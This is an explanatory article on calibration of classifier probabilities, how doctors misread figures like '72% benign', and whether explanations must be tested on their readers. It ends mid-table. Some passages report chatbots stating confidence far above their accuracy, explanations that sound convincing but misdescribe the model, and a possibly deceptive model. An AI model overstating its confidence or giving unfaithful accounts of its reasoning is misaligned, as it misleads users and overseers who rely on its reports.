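# Explaining machine-learning predictions to human readers, and how predicted probabilities are misread

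## What a classifier's predicted probability means

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient record, to one of several classes. Spam filters are classifiers, as are programs that sort pictures of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Most classifiers report a number along with the answer. For example, a doctor who uploads a picture of a mole may see "benign, 72%", perhaps with a coloured patch over the part of the picture that most influenced the result. A predicted probability is the number a classifier gives to a class for one case. The classifier's confidence is the predicted probability of the class it chose, as shown to the user.

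Researchers have done a lot of work on producing predicted probabilities, such as "72% benign", and the explanations that go with them, but less on checking how doctors interpret them. People misread these probabilities in several ways. Recognizing a misreading requires knowing the correct reading, which is not obvious for "72% benign".

### From photograph to label

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which turn the pixels, through many layers of arithmetic, into one raw score per class. Suppose the mole gets 1.94 for benign and 1.00 for malignant. Raw scores can be any size, negative included, and they add up to nothing in particular. A function called softmax converts them. If gᵢ is the raw score of class i, then

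pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + … + exp(gₖ))

Here exp(1.94) is about 6.96 and exp(1.00) about 2.72, so benign gets a probability of 6.96 / 9.68 = 0.72 and malignant gets 0.28. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the raw scores, so scores of 11.94 and 11.00 would give the same result.

The outputs look like probabilities because the softmax formula makes them positive and makes them sum to one, even in an untrained network. According to *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), a good match with observed frequencies is what justifies reading the outputs as probabilities, and softmax does not guarantee that match.

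The designers choose a threshold to turn the score of 0.72 into the label "benign". If the program calls a mole malignant whenever that class scores above 0.5, it labels this mole benign. With a threshold of 0.1, it would label the same mole suspicious. A threshold also discards information. In the rain-forecasting example from Google PAIR's 2022 explainer *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?*, a threshold of 0.4 treats forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 alike.

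In cancer screening, a label can mean something far from its everyday sense. Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography*, report on a competition to find the cancers among all the lesions visible in whole-body photographs. The evaluation set held 370,704 lesions, 342 of them malignant. With the threshold low enough to catch 80% of the cancers, the winning program flagged about fifty lesions for every cancer it found, so a flagged lesion had about a 2% chance of being malignant.

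The competition's winning program scored lesions from 0 to 1 and ranked them very well. Among the 91 patients with a melanoma, the scores averaged 0.465 over all lesions, so anyone who took them for probabilities would expect nearly half of those patients' lesions to be cancerous. The competition rewarded ranking, and a program can rank lesions well even if its scores don't match how often lesions are cancerous.

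### Calibration

The property that the winner's scores lacked is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability q, a share q turn out to belong to the class. Write Y = 1 for "the mole is benign" and p for the predicted probability of benign. Then calibration means that, for every q,

P(Y = 1 | p = q) = q

A classifier is calibrated at a score of 0.72 benign if 72 of every 100 moles with that score are benign. If doctors biopsied 100 such moles, chance alone would move the count by four or five either way, so 69 benign moles would be consistent with calibration, but 55 would mean that the classifier is overconfident at that score. Each mole was already benign or malignant before anyone photographed it, so the 72% describes the batch as a whole. Höltgen (2026) writes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration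 tells you how many events will occur "without telling you which ones".

Neural networks often fail this test straight after training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of their day, unlike those of a decade earlier, were poorly calibrated. They also found that a very simple fix, temperature scaling, worked on most of their datasets. It divides every raw score by one number, τ, before the softmax. With τ = 2, the mole's scores become 0.97 and 0.50, and its predicted probability falls from 0.72 to 0.62. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the most probable class does too. Engineers pick the τ that best fits a set of cases kept out of training. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a study of cervical cell samples in which temperature scaling cut the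 calibration error by 85 to 95%.

The usual measure of that error is the expected calibration error. One sorts the test cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 moles:

| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Correct answers | Share correct | Gap |
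|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 222 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 570 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The error is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.032, or about three percentage points, which is respectable. A skin-lesion classifier in *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) had an error of 0.022 on a standard public image collection.

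A low expected calibration error can still mislead. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that binning can hide opposite errors inside one bin. Suppose half the cases in a bin score 0.75 and are right 65% of the time, while the other half score 0.85 and are right 95% of the time. The bin's average score and accuracy are both 0.80, so its gap is zero, though every score is off by ten percentage points. The measure also considers only the top class. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes two models that give the same confidence to "no creature" in a picture but split the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". The expected calibration error treats the two outputs as identical, although the difference may matter for a self-driving car.

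### Three numbers on one screen

Suppose that 800 of those 1,000 moles were benign. The doctor's screen could then truthfully show three percentages.

The base rate, meaning how common a class is before anyone looks at the particular case, is 80% for benign moles. The program's stated accuracy, the share of all test cases it got right, is 85%, since the correct answers in the table add up to 850. This figure describes the whole system, so it is the same for every mole. The confidence for this mole is 72%.

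These numbers are more informative together than separately. An accuracy of 85% is only five points better than that of a program that labels every picture benign, which would score 80%. The prediction of "72% benign" is below the 80% base rate. The picture raised the chance of cancer from 20% to 28%, so it is mild evidence of cancer even though the program's label is "benign".

The program's confidence also depends on the base rate where it was trained. In this clinic, the odds of malignancy are 20 to 80 without the picture and 28 to 72 with it, so the picture multiplies the odds by about 1.56. If the program were moved to whole-body screening of the kind in the competition, where about one lesion in 1,084 is malignant, the same picture would raise the chance of cancer only to about one in 700, but the screen would still show 28%. This calculation makes the generous assumption that benign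 moles look the same in both places, and that malignant ones do too. In Google PAIR's weather example, a calibrated forecast stops being calibrated if it starts to rain less.

### Calibrated and still uninformative

Suppose 80% of the moles in a dataset are benign, and a classifier ignores the pictures and outputs "80% benign" for every mole. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero, because 80% of the moles given that probability are benign. But its predictions don't help a doctor distinguish benign moles from malignant ones.

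Torabian and Urner (2024) prove in *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* that calibration and accuracy are independent. Their example has only two kinds of case, equally common, one always positive and the other always negative. A predictor that assigns 0.5 to every case is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than a coin flip. A predictor that assigns 0.49 to the negatives and 0.51 to the positives classifies every case correctly but is badly calibrated.

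Statisticians can compare classifiers using proper scoring rules, which reward forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for benign and 0 for malignant. Lower scores are better. Suppose 800 of 1,000 moles are benign. A program that gives every mole a 0.8 probability of being benign is calibrated and scores 0.16. A calibrated program that gives 0.95 to 700 of the moles and 0.45 to the other 300 scores about 0.11.

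Torabian and Urner raise a second objection, which no scoring rule resolves. If a classifier is calibrated, 72% of all the cases it scores 0.72 are benign. Those cases are the reference class, the set that the percentage describes. The doctor doesn't know which cases are in it. She may picture moles like the one she is examining, but the set contains every mole the network maps to 0.72. For example, 100 such moles might include 60 small, even ones, of which 54 are benign, and 40 large, ragged ones, of which 18 are benign. Overall, 72% are benign, but the share is 90% among the small moles and 45% among the large ones. Torabian and Urner conclude that for most complex models, the guarantee of calibration is "meaningless" to the person who reads the probability.

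They propose that the groups of cases sharing a score should be few and recognisable. A small decision tree produces such groups by design, because it sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions and each end point is a group that can be described in words. On 36 public datasets, they compared such a tree with three standard ways of producing calibrated scores. Counting ties as wins, the tree had the lowest expected calibration error on 21 datasets, against 26 for a more elaborate tree method and 14 and 7 for two methods that adjust an existing model's scores. The tree did worst at ranking, with the best result on 19 datasets, against 27 to 32 for the others.

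So readable groups make the predictions somewhat worse, though less than one might fear. The simple tree also scored better on all 36 datasets by a measure that the two researchers devised, but they could apply it only to the two tree methods, and it favors the simple tree almost by construction. More importantly, they tested only the predictions, not whether a reader given the description of an end point understands the percentage any better. The approach also needs named features, because a tree that split on single pixels would not give readers a meaningful description.

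Even when readers understand which group a probability describes, they may not know whether it is the right group to use. The patient with the mole is also a woman, over sixty, fair-skinned and a patient of this particular clinic, and the share of benign moles may differ in each of those groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses it to challenge the common claim that a risk score "means the same thing" for everyone once it is calibrated within, say, each racial group. The claim would follow only if the score were calibrated within every group to which a person belongs. No imperfect classifier can meet that condition, because its scores are not calibrated within the group made up of all the cases it gets wrong.

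Höltgen argues that every probability depends on someone's choice of what to take into account. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, the number presumably came from data on women with the same gene mutation. Doctors who grouped women differently would have given her another number, and neither would be her "true" risk.

"Meaningless" still seems too strong, because Höltgen also shows that a calibrated probability can be useful even when nobody can describe its reference class. A clinic that handles a thousand moles a year can add up the predicted probabilities to estimate how many cancers to expect. If the forecasts are calibrated among cases with the same stakes, the policy that looks best according to the forecasts will also have the best total outcome. This guarantee covers the clinic's total over many cases, so it is much less useful to a patient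 with one mole.

### When a chatbot states its own confidence

Many people now get percentages from chatbots, which produce them differently from classifiers. A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that users see only the text. If a user asks how sure the chatbot is and it replies "80%", that figure is also generated text, not one of the computed probabilities. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) says the model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right".

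The confidence a language model states need not match its internal confidence. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found no significant correlation between models' stated confidence and the uncertainty in their token probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence of four models, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for their internal confidence. That comparison favors internal confidence, because the researchers had already recalibrated it. When they also recalibrated stated confidence, its error fell below 0.04, so the stated numbers were informative but poorly scaled. Stated confidence is also not always worse than internal confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that disagree about which is better and shows that the result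 can depend on how one measures them.

Recent results are discouraging for users who see only a model's raw statement of confidence. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested the best image-reading models then available on 161 tasks from laboratory work, such as counting cells or reading a gel, which specialists find straightforward. The top two models got 26.5% right. The study also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1, "essentially guessing", to 5, with 4 meaning "likely correct". Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 rated more than 96% of their answers 4 or 5. No model was right more than 30% of the time when it gave a 4 or 5.

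Like the lazy mole program, a confidence rating that hardly ever changes does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it isn't calibrated either. The other seven models did somewhat better, with high-confidence answers 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. These confidence figures come from models answering in one go, unaided. When given software to crop and measure the images, the best model solved about 66% of the tasks.

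*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three cheaper models on 78 cases that patients had photographed themselves. The models' confidence ratings were too high and almost unrelated to how hard the case was. Answers were counted as right if they agreed with dermatologists, who often disagree with each other. A dermatologist's first diagnosis appeared on the list of at least one of two colleagues only 58% of the time.

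### Understanding, believing, acting

Even if the predicted probability is accurate, the doctor still has to understand it as the share of moles with this score that are cancerous. She then has to form a belief about this mole by combining the probability with information the program didn't have, such as the mole having doubled in size since spring. Finally, she has to act, by removing the mole, waiting, or sending the patient home.

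An example in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the last step. Someone must decide whether to salt a car park overnight. Salting when it does not freeze loses 10 points, failing to salt when it does freeze loses 100, and the other two outcomes lose none. If the chance of freezing is p, not salting loses 100p points on average and salting loses 10(1 − p). These losses are equal at p = 1/11, about 9%, which Wu and colleagues round to 10%. With a forecast of 10.56%, the right choice is therefore to salt, even though it will probably not freeze. A caretaker who understands and believes that forecast but does not salt has gone wrong only at the last step.

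In medicine, too, a 70% probability of disease can be too low to justify treatment if the treatment would badly harm a healthy patient, as Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022) point out in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers*. By the same reasoning, a 28% chance of cancer can be high enough to justify removing a mole that the classifier labels "benign".

Misreading a predicted probability and misweighting it are different mistakes that need different remedies. Someone who takes "72%" for the program's overall accuracy has misread it. Misweighting means understanding exactly what the number means but giving it too much or too little influence on a belief or decision. Better wording might correct misreading without reducing misweighting. An experimenter who records only whether people salted the car park cannot tell the two mistakes apart, since many different beliefs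 lead to the same choice. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for their beliefs directly or offering them a finer range of actions.

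## The argument that explanations must be judged by their readers

Researchers call the coloured patch on the doctor's screen an explanation, because it is meant to show why the system gave its answer. Other common kinds are a list of the patient's details with a weight for each, a short set of rules, a few similar past cases, or a sentence of text. Engineers can produce all of these without ever meeting a doctor. Critics of that practice argue roughly as follows:

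1. People make explanations so that someone will understand something or decide better.
2. Whether an explanation succeeds therefore depends on what that person infers from it.
3. Nobody can predict that inference just from knowing that the explanation is correct, or that it is simple.

Researchers who never test their explanations on readers have not shown that those explanations succeed, though the explanations may still work very well.

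### Where the premises come from

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define a machine-learning system's interpretability as its ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They found that researchers mostly relied on a feeling that they would know interpretability when they saw it. For example, a researcher would declare short lists of rules interpretable, then look for the most accurate short list. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this was not unreasonable, since researchers are human too. But researchers can't tell from impressions whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples, so Doshi-Velez and Kim called for experiments with people.

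Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, put less trust in researchers' impressions. The people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation helps a layperson, which Miller and colleagues had compared to "the inmates running the asylum". Miller surveyed over 250 social science publications on how people explain things to one another and found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. A patient may want to know why the program classified a mole as "benign" rather than "malignant", while the doctor wants to know why it gave 72% when a similar mole got 95% yesterday. One coloured patch can hardly answer both questions. People also pick out one or two causes instead of expecting a complete list, and they fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes. They find statistical reasons unsatisfying unless a cause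 comes with them, which is a problem for a program whose main output is a probability.

These findings mostly concern people explaining everyday events to each other. Miller expects them to apply to software as well, partly because people attribute human traits to artificial agents, but this needs testing too.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) has the best examples for the third premise. Lipton questions the common claim that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are easier to interpret than neural networks. Most people could work through a linear model with 20 weights, he argues, but few would claim to grasp a thousand at once. Even a single weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If the people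 at most risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated, a model that leaves out age may give vaccination a positive weight, correctly reflecting that vaccinated people catch more flu. That weight is about as simple as an explanation can be, and it is an accurate part of the model, but a reader could still wrongly conclude from it that the vaccine causes flu.

Lipton also found that people want interpretability for several reasons, including to trust a model, to find causes and to know whether the model will work in a new setting. Anyone who claims that a model is interpretable should therefore say which kind of interpretability they mean. If they add explanations to an opaque model after the fact, they should state the purpose and show that the explanations serve it.

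### Definition, evaluation or interface

Doshi-Velez and Kim include the reader in their definition of interpretability. Similarly, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, judge an interpretation by its predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy, and they measure relevancy relative to a human audience. The same decision tree may therefore be interpretable to a statistician but not to a patient.

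A more moderate view keeps the definition unchanged but requires that readers be part of the evaluation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this view. It surveys mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour, and proposes evaluating findings on five dimensions. Four of them can be assessed using only the model, including whether the finding identifies the real causes and whether it still holds when the random seed changes. The fifth, human interpretability, is measured partly by how much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it.

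Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the best explanation "interpreter-relative", because it depends on which concepts the reader already has and on what the reader wants to do. Their test of faithfulness, however, doesn't consider the reader. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own intermediate values, layer by layer. Taken alone, this definition could encourage the weakest view, which treats an explanation as finished once it describes the model correctly and leaves readers to whoever designs the screen.

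The three premises support the moderate view. They can't settle how to define "interpretability", but a researcher who defines it without reference to readers still needs some evidence that the explanations help. Leaving readers' needs to the screen designers is not enough, because the problem is often in the explanation's content. To interpret the vaccination weight correctly, for example, readers need to know what the model left out, and a change of colour or layout wouldn't tell them.

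### The exact figure and its gist

In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) gives a psychological account of why correct information can lead readers to different conclusions. The report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes explanation from interpretation, which computer scientists often treat as the same. An explanation, in this narrower sense, describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation is what the output means for someone's purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

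Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a theory of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people who read a number store it in several forms at once. The verbatim form is the exact figure, and the others, called gists, are simpler and carry the meaning. The crudest gist separates "some" from "none", and a slightly finer one separates "more" from "less". People prefer to decide using the crudest gist that distinguishes their options, and they use the exact figure only if no gist does.

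The gist a reader takes from a number depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose two programs sort online accounts into malicious and harmless, with equal numbers of each. One is right 52.4% of the time and the other 26.7%. A novice prefers the first program. An expert sees that it is barely better than tossing a coin and takes the gist to be "no accuracy". For the second program, the expert's gist is "some accuracy", because swapping its two labels would make it right 73.3% of the time.

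In Broniatowski's medical example, a program estimates a 5 to 10% chance that a patient's sore throat is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation would list the symptoms, multiply each by its coefficient and add up the results to get the 5 to 10%. An interpretation would be that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping, may have unpleasant side effects, and harm other people by promoting resistance when used unnecessarily. Broniatowski notes that an experienced doctor might still prescribe them, reasoning that it is better to be safe than sorry. Doctors who read the number correctly can take it to mean "virtually no chance" or "some chance", and these two gists lead to opposite decisions. Similarly, a doctor can take "72% benign" to mean "probably harmless" or "cancer not ruled out".

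Anyone who supplies an interpretation along with a number has already chosen a gist for the reader. Broniatowski's recommendation that system output "must communicate the gist" passes over this difficulty rather quickly. Broniatowski also strongly favours the report's theory over its competitors, and cites only preliminary data for the claim that interpreting and explaining are distinct processes. The report's more modest conclusion is easier to accept: no single measure of interpretability fits everyone, because people differ in mathematical skill, in knowledge of the subject and in how much they like to deliberate.

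### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar demand of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make their operation transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations or people who use the system in their work, so for the mole program the article protects the hospital's understanding more directly than the patient's. Its second paragraph, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 13*, requires instructions for use that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers".

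Both paragraphs set a standard that depends on readers, since instructions are comprehensible only if someone understands them. But neither requires the provider to test this on anyone. The appliedAI Institute's guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the engineering practices that help providers comply. A provider could add such a technique and still leave deployers unable to interpret the output.

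Providers do not have to comply yet. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. The later date would probably apply to a mole classifier sold as a medical device.

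### Objections about the purpose of explanations

The premise that explanations exist to help someone understand or decide can seem too narrow, because scientists also use them as a source of hypotheses and engineers use them to find faults. Broniatowski describes an image classifier, meant to tell wolves from huskies, that mistook a husky for a wolf. LIME, a method that marks the parts of an input that most affected one prediction, marked the snow in the background. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that researchers could evaluate models by interpreting them, because interpretation can find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, expose faulty mechanisms behind acceptable outputs and predict problems before they arise. They want the claims in an interpretation to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and these standards don't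 depend on who reads it.

But an engineer who notices the snow and retrains the classifier is also a reader who has inferred something and acted on it. The engineer finds out fairly soon whether the inference was right, because a wrong diagnosis leaves the fault in place. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this directly by comparing how many errors people repair with and without the explanation. Explanations used in debugging and science also have readers, though these readers are specialists and the test is easier to run.

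Automated audits are a harder case for the argument because the reader may be a program. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, point out that AI agents now do much of data analysis with tools designed for people. The researchers had a coding agent invent statistical models whose printed descriptions were meant for a language model to read. They scored each description by giving it to a language model and asking questions, such as what the statistical model predicts for certain inputs or which input matters most. TabPFN, the existing method that predicted best, passed 17% of 157 such tests. One of the new models predicted nearly as well and passed 71%. When the researchers gave four data-analysis agents a package of ten new models, the agents' scores on a benchmark of research questions rose by 8% to 73%.

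No person read any of those descriptions for the tests, but Singh and colleagues still judged them by their reader. They examined what the reader could infer from a description, rather than assuming that a correct or short one would be good enough. The argument should therefore apply to all readers, human or not. Success with one kind of reader is also poor evidence of success with another, since a description that a language model can use may be useless to a doctor. If the agent reports its conclusions to a person, someone has to check how that person understands the report.

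Another objection to the same premise is that accuracy matters more than understanding. Lipton writes that if trusting a model only means being confident that it performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Lipton also warns that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust might get in the way of better health care if opaque models perform better. Doshi-Velez and Kim agree that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. Their examples include sorting letters by postal code and avoiding collisions between aircraft.

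Doshi-Velez and Kim think that explanations become necessary when nobody can write down the full goal. For instance, a clinical program may choose the treatment that best controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking it. Testing how well the program controls cholesterol wouldn't reveal this problem, even if the results were excellent. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty, which can be measured and used in calculations. When a program rates a mole "72% benign", the percentage expresses the program's uncertainty about the mole, but it doesn't account for anything the designers forgot to include.

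The accuracy objection is a good reason to leave out some explanations, but not to show ones whose effect nobody has checked. It is also strongest where the program acts alone. If a doctor makes the final decision, patients depend on the combined accuracy of the doctor and the program, and the doctor will draw some conclusion from whatever is on the screen, even if the coloured patch is replaced with "this system is 85% accurate".

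### Faithful and plausible explanations

Some researchers also object that human judges can find an explanation convincing even when it misdescribes the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, engineers can train a separate program to write reasons in the style of human reasons. These will be plausible, but they need not reflect what the model did.

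Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's reasoning. People can't tell whether it does, since anyone who already knew the reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers should test the model instead, for example by deleting the words an explanation marks as decisive and seeing whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees, because every explanation is an approximation and will be wrong about some inputs.

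Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, go further and ask researchers to stop using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanations. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) They define plausibility as the similarity between the system's explanation and a human one. In the mole example, dermatologists might outline the area that matters to them, and a computer would measure how much the coloured patch overlaps that area. They cite a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that included a numerical evaluation, 62 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

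Jin and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program that is right 90% of the time. Suppose that more plausible explanations lead doctors to accept its prediction in an extra 5% of cases, and that the explanations look equally good whether the prediction is right or wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, doctors then accept 50 more predictions, of which 5 are wrong. Jin and colleagues count those 5 as the harm but leave out the other 45, which are right. Accepting the 50 predictions makes doctors less accurate only if they would have got more than 45 of those cases right by themselves. If they would have got 40 right, they do better. The example does show that a plausible explanation doesn't help a doctor tell the 5 wrong predictions from the 45 right ones. Plausibility would be useful if strange-looking explanations tended to go with wrong predictions, because doctors could then treat the strangeness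 as a warning. Jin and colleagues accept this use of plausibility, as a way to measure how useful explanations are to their users.

These are strong objections to asking people whether they approve of an explanation, but they don't apply to testing what people infer from it. An experimenter can show people an explanation and a new picture, ask them to predict the program's answer, and then run the program to check. Nobody has to give an opinion on the explanation's quality. An overlap score, by contrast, can be high even if no reader has ever tried to use the explanation.

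The premise that an explanation's success depends on the reader's inference is incomplete. If the purpose is to understand the model, the inference must also be true of the model, and only tests on the model can establish that. Reader studies and faithfulness tests measure different things, so a good result in one can't make up for a missing result in the other.

### When the readers are experts

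Mechanistic interpretability research is mostly done by researchers for other researchers. These readers know the methods and check one another's results, so perhaps they will usually draw the right conclusion from a correct explanation. If so, the premise that an explanation's correctness doesn't predict what readers infer from it would be false for them, and testing them would waste money.

Recent work in mechanistic interpretability supports this argument only in part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as seeking explanations that are about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes step by step, and can be refuted. None of these conditions mentions a reader. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect research on how people interact with computers to play "a key role", because what counts as an accessible explanation depends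 on who receives it. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), says that a good explanation helps the listener understand the phenomenon better.

Barez and colleagues warn that explanations interpretability researchers understand may be opaque to experts in medicine or law, and vice versa. They also concede that human studies are slow, expensive and subjective, and call them a bottleneck. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which even technically trained experts put too much trust in the faithfulness of explanations.

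The chance to be proved wrong protects experts better than their training does. If a researcher claims that one component causes a certain behaviour, colleagues can switch the component off and see whether the behaviour stops, so a mistaken inference has a fair chance of being found. The case for separate reader studies is therefore weaker for explanations that experts write for each other, at least when the claims are precise enough to refute. It is not weaker when a company passes the same finding to a regulator, who can't repeat the experiment and has to rely on a summary.

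Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a large language model explain itself in conversation while tracking what the user knows and where the user is confused. The aim is for the user to understand, and they compare the model to a teacher, whose success depends on how much the student comprehends. They admit that this method may miss important behaviour, and that inspecting a model's internals directly may suit high-stakes uses better, especially if the model might be deceptive. The method is also hard to evaluate, since each user's replies change the explanation and no two people get the same one. They suggest letting language models stand in for users in some tests, which would again leave open whether people understand.

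### Three test cases

Suppose someone explains the mole classifier by printing every weight in the network. The printout is perfectly faithful, since it is the model, but it is useless to the doctor and to nearly everyone else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers already have this complete knowledge of neural networks and still don't understand them. Judging the printout by its readers correctly rules it out as an explanation, because no human reader can infer anything from it.

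Shortening the printout still requires knowing the reader's purpose, because that determines what can safely be left out. Someone who wants a guarantee that the classifier never misses a certain type of melanoma needs far more detail than someone who wants a rough idea of which features it uses.

A convincing but false explanation is more troublesome. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that classifies texts and marks the words that supposedly led to its answer. In fact the marked items are chosen at random, from meaningful words when the program is right and from punctuation when it is wrong. Users find marks on meaningful words more convincing, so they accept the right answers more often. They make better decisions than they would without the marks, even though everything they believe about how the program works is false.

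According to the first premise, an explanation should help someone to "understand something or decide better". The random marks improve decisions but damage understanding, so the premise contains two standards that can conflict. If users only need to know when to trust the program, the marks work as a warning, although a plain warning would be more honest. If users need to know the program's reasons, the marks are worthless. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation she takes to be the model's real reasoning. Because the faithfulness of that explanation has legal consequences, they think a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. The random marks would do well in an experiment that recorded only users' decisions. To detect the problem, the experimenter would have to ask users what they believe about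 the program and compare their answers with the truth.

Readers can still misread an explanation that is faithful and easy to follow. Lipton and Broniatowski both discuss a model that estimated the risk of death for patients with pneumonia and gave lower estimates for those who also had asthma. Broniatowski describes a type of model that draws a separate curve for each feature, so anyone can see this effect. The curve is faithful because the model does lower its estimate when a patient has asthma. The pattern in the records was also real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received such good treatment that fewer of them died.

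Readers can draw different conclusions from the same correct and simple curve. One who takes it to mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia may decide that these patients can safely wait, and some of them could die as a result. Another who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous will suspect that the model has missed something and ask how the hospitals treated those patients. Broniatowski notes that recognising the problem takes considerable medical knowledge. A specialist might well have it, but a hospital manager or a patient might not, and the only way to find out how many of these readers would be misled is to show them the curve and ask what they conclude.

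## How well readers understand explanations when tested

Researchers can test what readers conclude from an explanation in several ways, and the result can depend heavily on which they choose. Suppose a researcher gives doctors the mole program with its coloured patch. She can ask comprehension questions, such as which part of the picture influenced the result most. She can show the doctors a new mole and ask what the program will call it, which is known as forward simulation. She can ask what they believe, such as how likely the mole is to be cancerous or how well they think they understand the program. She can also measure their reliance, meaning how far they follow the program's advice, or count how often they make the right decision.

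All of these measures can mislead. Doctors can answer some comprehension questions by reading the answer off the screen. They can do well at forward simulation just by noticing that the program labels most moles benign. They may be wrong when they rate their own understanding. More reliance is an improvement only if the doctors follow good advice and reject bad advice. Decision quality matters most to patients, but a skilled doctor can decide well while ignoring the explanation, so the researcher also needs a comparison group that doesn't see it.

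### Passing one test and failing another

Goldstein, Hofman, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used several of these measures on the same people. In their first experiment, 1,250 people paid to do small online tasks estimated the prices of New York apartments. About a fifth worked alone, and the rest had help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The researchers chose the apartments and models so that every group with a model saw the same predicted prices for the ordinary apartments, and only the presentation differed.

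For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Model on the screen | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own price and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 |
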